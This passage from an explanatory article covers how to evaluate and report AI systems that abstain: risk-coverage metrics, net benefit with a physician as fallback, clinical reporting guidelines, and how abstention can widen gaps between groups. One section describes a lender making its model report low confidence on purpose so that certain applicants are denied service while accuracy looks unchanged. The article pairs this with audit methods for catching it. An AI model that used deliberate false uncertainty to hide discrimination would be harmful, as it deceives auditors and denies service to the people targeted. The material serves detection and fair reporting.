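where a is the system's accuracy when it answers everything and q is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. With an accuracy of 80%, as in the thousand-case example, AUGRC is 10% for a random ordering and 2% for a perfect one.

The choice between AURC and AUGRC changes which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method ranked higher by AURC than another despite having lower accuracy and a worse ordering. The other method had made a handful of very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so a few labelling mistakes can decide an AURC comparison.

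AURC also depends on how good the model is. Jürgens and colleagues point out that a weak model has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Their rescaled version, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, is meant to correct for this, but it still gives extra weight to confident errors. On that scale, A scores 0.43 and B scores 1.36.

Papers also calculate these areas differently. For the five cases, the AUGRC formula gives 16% for A and 20% for B instead of 20% and 24%, because it joins the points with straight lines from zero rather than averaging the steps. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that its AURC values are slightly larger than some definitions would give, and that pooling the predictions of several trained models can give a quite different result from averaging their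 separate AURCs. Areas are therefore comparable only within a study, or between studies that calculate them in the same way.

Neither area includes the fallback, and in their usual form both count every error equally. Suppose two systems each make one trivial error and one fatal error, at the same two ranks but in opposite order. The systems have identical areas, although only one is likely to withhold the fatal advice. *UtilityBench* proves this for AURC and shows that AURC can even rate the more harmful system as better.

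### Comparing at one coverage

At 80% coverage, A's selective risk is 50% and B's is 25%. A does better on both areas, but a clinic that has to answer 80% of its cases would make half as many errors with B. Developers can use areas, which average over many thresholds, to choose among methods, but users need the results at the *operating point*, the one threshold their system uses.

*Risk at matched coverage* compares two systems after adjusting them to answer the same share of cases. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for it with two models. The first answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%), so which model looks better depends on which count is used. The second model might also be right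 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Any single score over all questions also implicitly assigns a value to abstaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers scores it the same as a right one. Accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers scores it halfway between the two.

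Comparing systems at matched coverage avoids that choice, but the result can reverse at another coverage level, as it does for A and B. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Two systems with the same coverage may still answer different cases, so evaluators should also report how each did on the cases both answered.

### Net benefit with the fallback included

Medical researchers use *net benefit* to combine good and bad actions in one number. In the form that *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) gives, it is

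TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients the system correctly selects for treatment, FP is the number it incorrectly selects, and N is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the probability of disease at which a clinician or patient would choose treatment. When t is 0.8, one unneeded treatment cancels out four needed ones.

Treating the good and bad actions in the thousand-case example as right and wrong treatments, recommending on every case has a net benefit of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Abstaining on 300 raises it to 0.665 − 0.035 × 4 = 0.525, if nothing happens to those 300 cases. To include the physician, an evaluator adds her 270 good and 30 bad decisions and subtracts the cost of her time. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) describes a similar deduction for costs that belong to one strategy, called "test harm". The result is

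0.935 − 0.065 × 4 − 0.09 = 0.585

This is the gain of 585 per 1,000 cases from the earlier table. N has to include the abstentions, because dividing by only the 700 answered cases would raise the figure from 0.525 to 0.75 without improving any outcomes.

Net benefit depends on t, and people disagree about how bad an unneeded treatment is, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. If nothing happens after an abstention, recommending on every case has the higher net benefit whenever t is below 0.45. This threshold is equivalent to the break-even point in the theory section. A reader who sees only the total, 0.585, can't tell how many good actions the system gave up, how much work the physician did, or which patients waited.

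### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical journals use checklists to make study reports complete enough to judge. The main checklists for AI cover parts of abstention, but a study can follow them and still report it badly.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum these studies should report. Item 19 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires authors to explain how they handled indeterminate results. The checklist also requires them to say whether they set cut-offs in advance, draw a diagram of how participants moved through the study, and tabulate the AI's results against the true ones.

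An author could satisfy item 19 by writing that the study excluded indeterminate results. A reader would then have to look in the diagram to see how many there were, and might not find out how many of those patients had the disease.

This requirement is older than STARD-AI, and researchers have often ignored it. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% reported how they handled indeterminate results.

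*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomised trials. The extension, CONSORT-AI, requires authors to explain how they assessed and handled poor or missing input data, including any effect on patients' care. In the first vote, 77% of the experts supported this item, just short of the 80% it needed, and 97% supported it after the group reworded it.

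The core CONSORT items also require trials to report the number of participants in each analysis and any exclusions after randomisation, with reasons. If researchers find that a scan collected after randomisation is unusable, CONSORT-AI counts the patient as excluded from the analysis rather than never enrolled.

These items fit less well when a system abstains on a clear scan because the diagnosis is ambiguous. The input isn't poor, and nobody has necessarily excluded the patient. CONSORT-AI has an item on performance errors, and under its glossary "the inability to produce an output" can count as one, but the investigators decide whether it does.

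Both guidelines also let researchers set minimum standards for the data before a study begins. If a trial admits only sharp photographs, the system may rarely abstain in the trial but often abstain in a clinic. Authors have to report these standards, so readers can check whether a low abstention rate is due to the system or to the standards.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI appeared and found that the median trial met 90% of the guideline's requirements, though only ten trials said they had used it. But a trial could meet every requirement and still leave a reader unsure how often the system abstained on usable data.

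For other stages of research, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers clinical prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers the early use of decision-support systems in live clinical settings. Researchers following any of these guidelines can add the full counts themselves.

### Results for each group

A system can improve on average and get worse for some of the people it serves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets where models were known to rely on misleading clues. One dataset had 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

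The other datasets covered hair colour in photographs of celebrities, abusive online comments, birds against land or water backgrounds, and whether one sentence follows from another. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group that started with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed:

- On the celebrity photographs, accuracy in this group fell as the model abstained more.
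- On the X-rays, comments and birds, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model went from answering everything to answering half. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Abstaining can lower accuracy on the remaining answers because a model that relies on a misleading clue is often confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 40 of the 100 people in a group. It gets 30 of its 65 low-confidence answers right, but only 10 of its 35 high-confidence answers. If it withholds the low-confidence answers, its accuracy in this group drops from 40% to 29%.

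Jones and colleagues prove a condition that determines whether a stricter confidence threshold raises or lowers a group's accuracy. They score each answer by its confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. When a group's scores are spread symmetrically and meet a technical condition, as a bell curve does, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if the group's full-coverage accuracy is at least 50% and lowers it if not. Real groups can depart from this pattern. On the bird and X-ray datasets, accuracy in the worst group started above 50% but didn't rise steadily, because the scores were skewed.

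They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at every threshold but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst group. Much of the benefit of abstaining went to groups that the models already served well.

#### Proposed remedies

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with group DRO, which trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently performs worst on. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups when they answered everything, and accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as they abstained more. The method needs a group label for each training example, which many organisations don't have or may not collect. Jones and colleagues also leave open whether it is fair for a system to answer some groups less often than others.

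Other researchers work on the abstention rule. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a system forced to answer every case can't always meet certain standards of fairness, so abstaining can help. In 2024, Yin and colleagues designed algorithms that balance abstentions across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that most such methods are flawed because they rely on confidence scores or user-chosen thresholds and check fairness only for broad groups. Older women from one region could fare badly even if the results look fine for women, for older people and for the region as a whole.

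#### People with little data

Equal error rates can hide very unequal service. Suppose 900 of the thousand cases come from established users and 100 from new ones:

| | Established users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 900 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 230 | 70 |
| Coverage | 74% | 30% |
| Errors among recommendations | 33 of 670 (4.9%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The overall coverage of 70% describes neither group. The error rate for new users is also very uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 21%. If the fallback is a good physician, new users may be better off than established ones. If there is no fallback, most new users get no service, and the system may collect too little data about them to improve.

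*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model tends to be more uncertain about groups with few examples in its training data, so abstaining can widen existing differences. The Indian eye-screening system also rejected older patients' photographs more often.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a different rule for small groups. When a group has too few records to determine a prediction, the method uses the larger groups to which its members belong. It abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. More people get an answer this way, but the answer may be wrong for a small group that differs from the larger ones.

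### Abstaining on purpose to deny service

An organisation could also use abstention to hide discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but might alert a regulator by refusing them openly. The lender could make its model report low confidence for those applicants, so that they face a long review and many give up. Its records would show few refusals, and the system would appear cautious.

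Rabanser and colleagues show that this is technically possible without making the model less accurate. On a set of loan records, they lowered the model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of all cases. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 91.8% overall and from 93.6% to 93.7% within the targeted group. An auditor who checked only accuracy, even group by group, would find nothing wrong.

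The manipulation leaves the model right much more often than its confidence implies. An auditor can look for this by grouping predictions into confidence bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of predictions that are right. On the loan records, the average gap across all bands rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap in the band containing the targeted applicants was 11 points. Auditors should therefore check each band as well as the average.

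A lender could also cheat by giving the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from its real model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case on the loan records, but about five and a half minutes per photograph for one image model, which is too slow for a large audit.

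The check works only if the auditor's data include enough of the targeted people, and a smaller reduction in confidence is harder to detect. A gap can also arise by accident, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent.

Publishing the accuracy of the withheld predictions for each group would also help. If a lender says it is too unsure to decide on some applicants, but its withheld predictions for them are right 94% of the time, it should have to explain why it abstained.

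### A reporting table

The middle column below uses the thousand-case example with the physician as the fallback. The threshold entry is invented for illustration. There may be no way to tell from medical records whether the withheld recommendations were good, and "unknown" is then the right entry.

| What to report | Example | Your system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same system recommending on every case | |
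| Fallback | A physician decides | |
| Threshold, and when the team set it | 0.80, set on other data before the test | |
| Cases excluded before the system received them, with reasons | None | |
| Cases received | 1,000 | |
| Recommendations: good, bad | 665, 35 | |
| Abstentions | 300 | |
| Withheld recommendations: good, bad | 135, 165 | |
| Fallback results: good, bad, no action, lost to follow-up | 270, 30, 0, 0 | |
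| Final bad actions, as a share of all cases | 6.5%, down from 20% | |
| Cost of review and delay | 300 reviews, each worth 0.3 of a good action | |
| Net gain per case, and the weights behind it | 0.585, if a bad action does four times as much harm as a good one does good | |
| Coverage for each group | Established users 74%, new users 30% | |
| Selective risk for each group | Established users 4.9%, new users 6.7% | |
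| Accuracy of withheld recommendations for each group | Unknown | |
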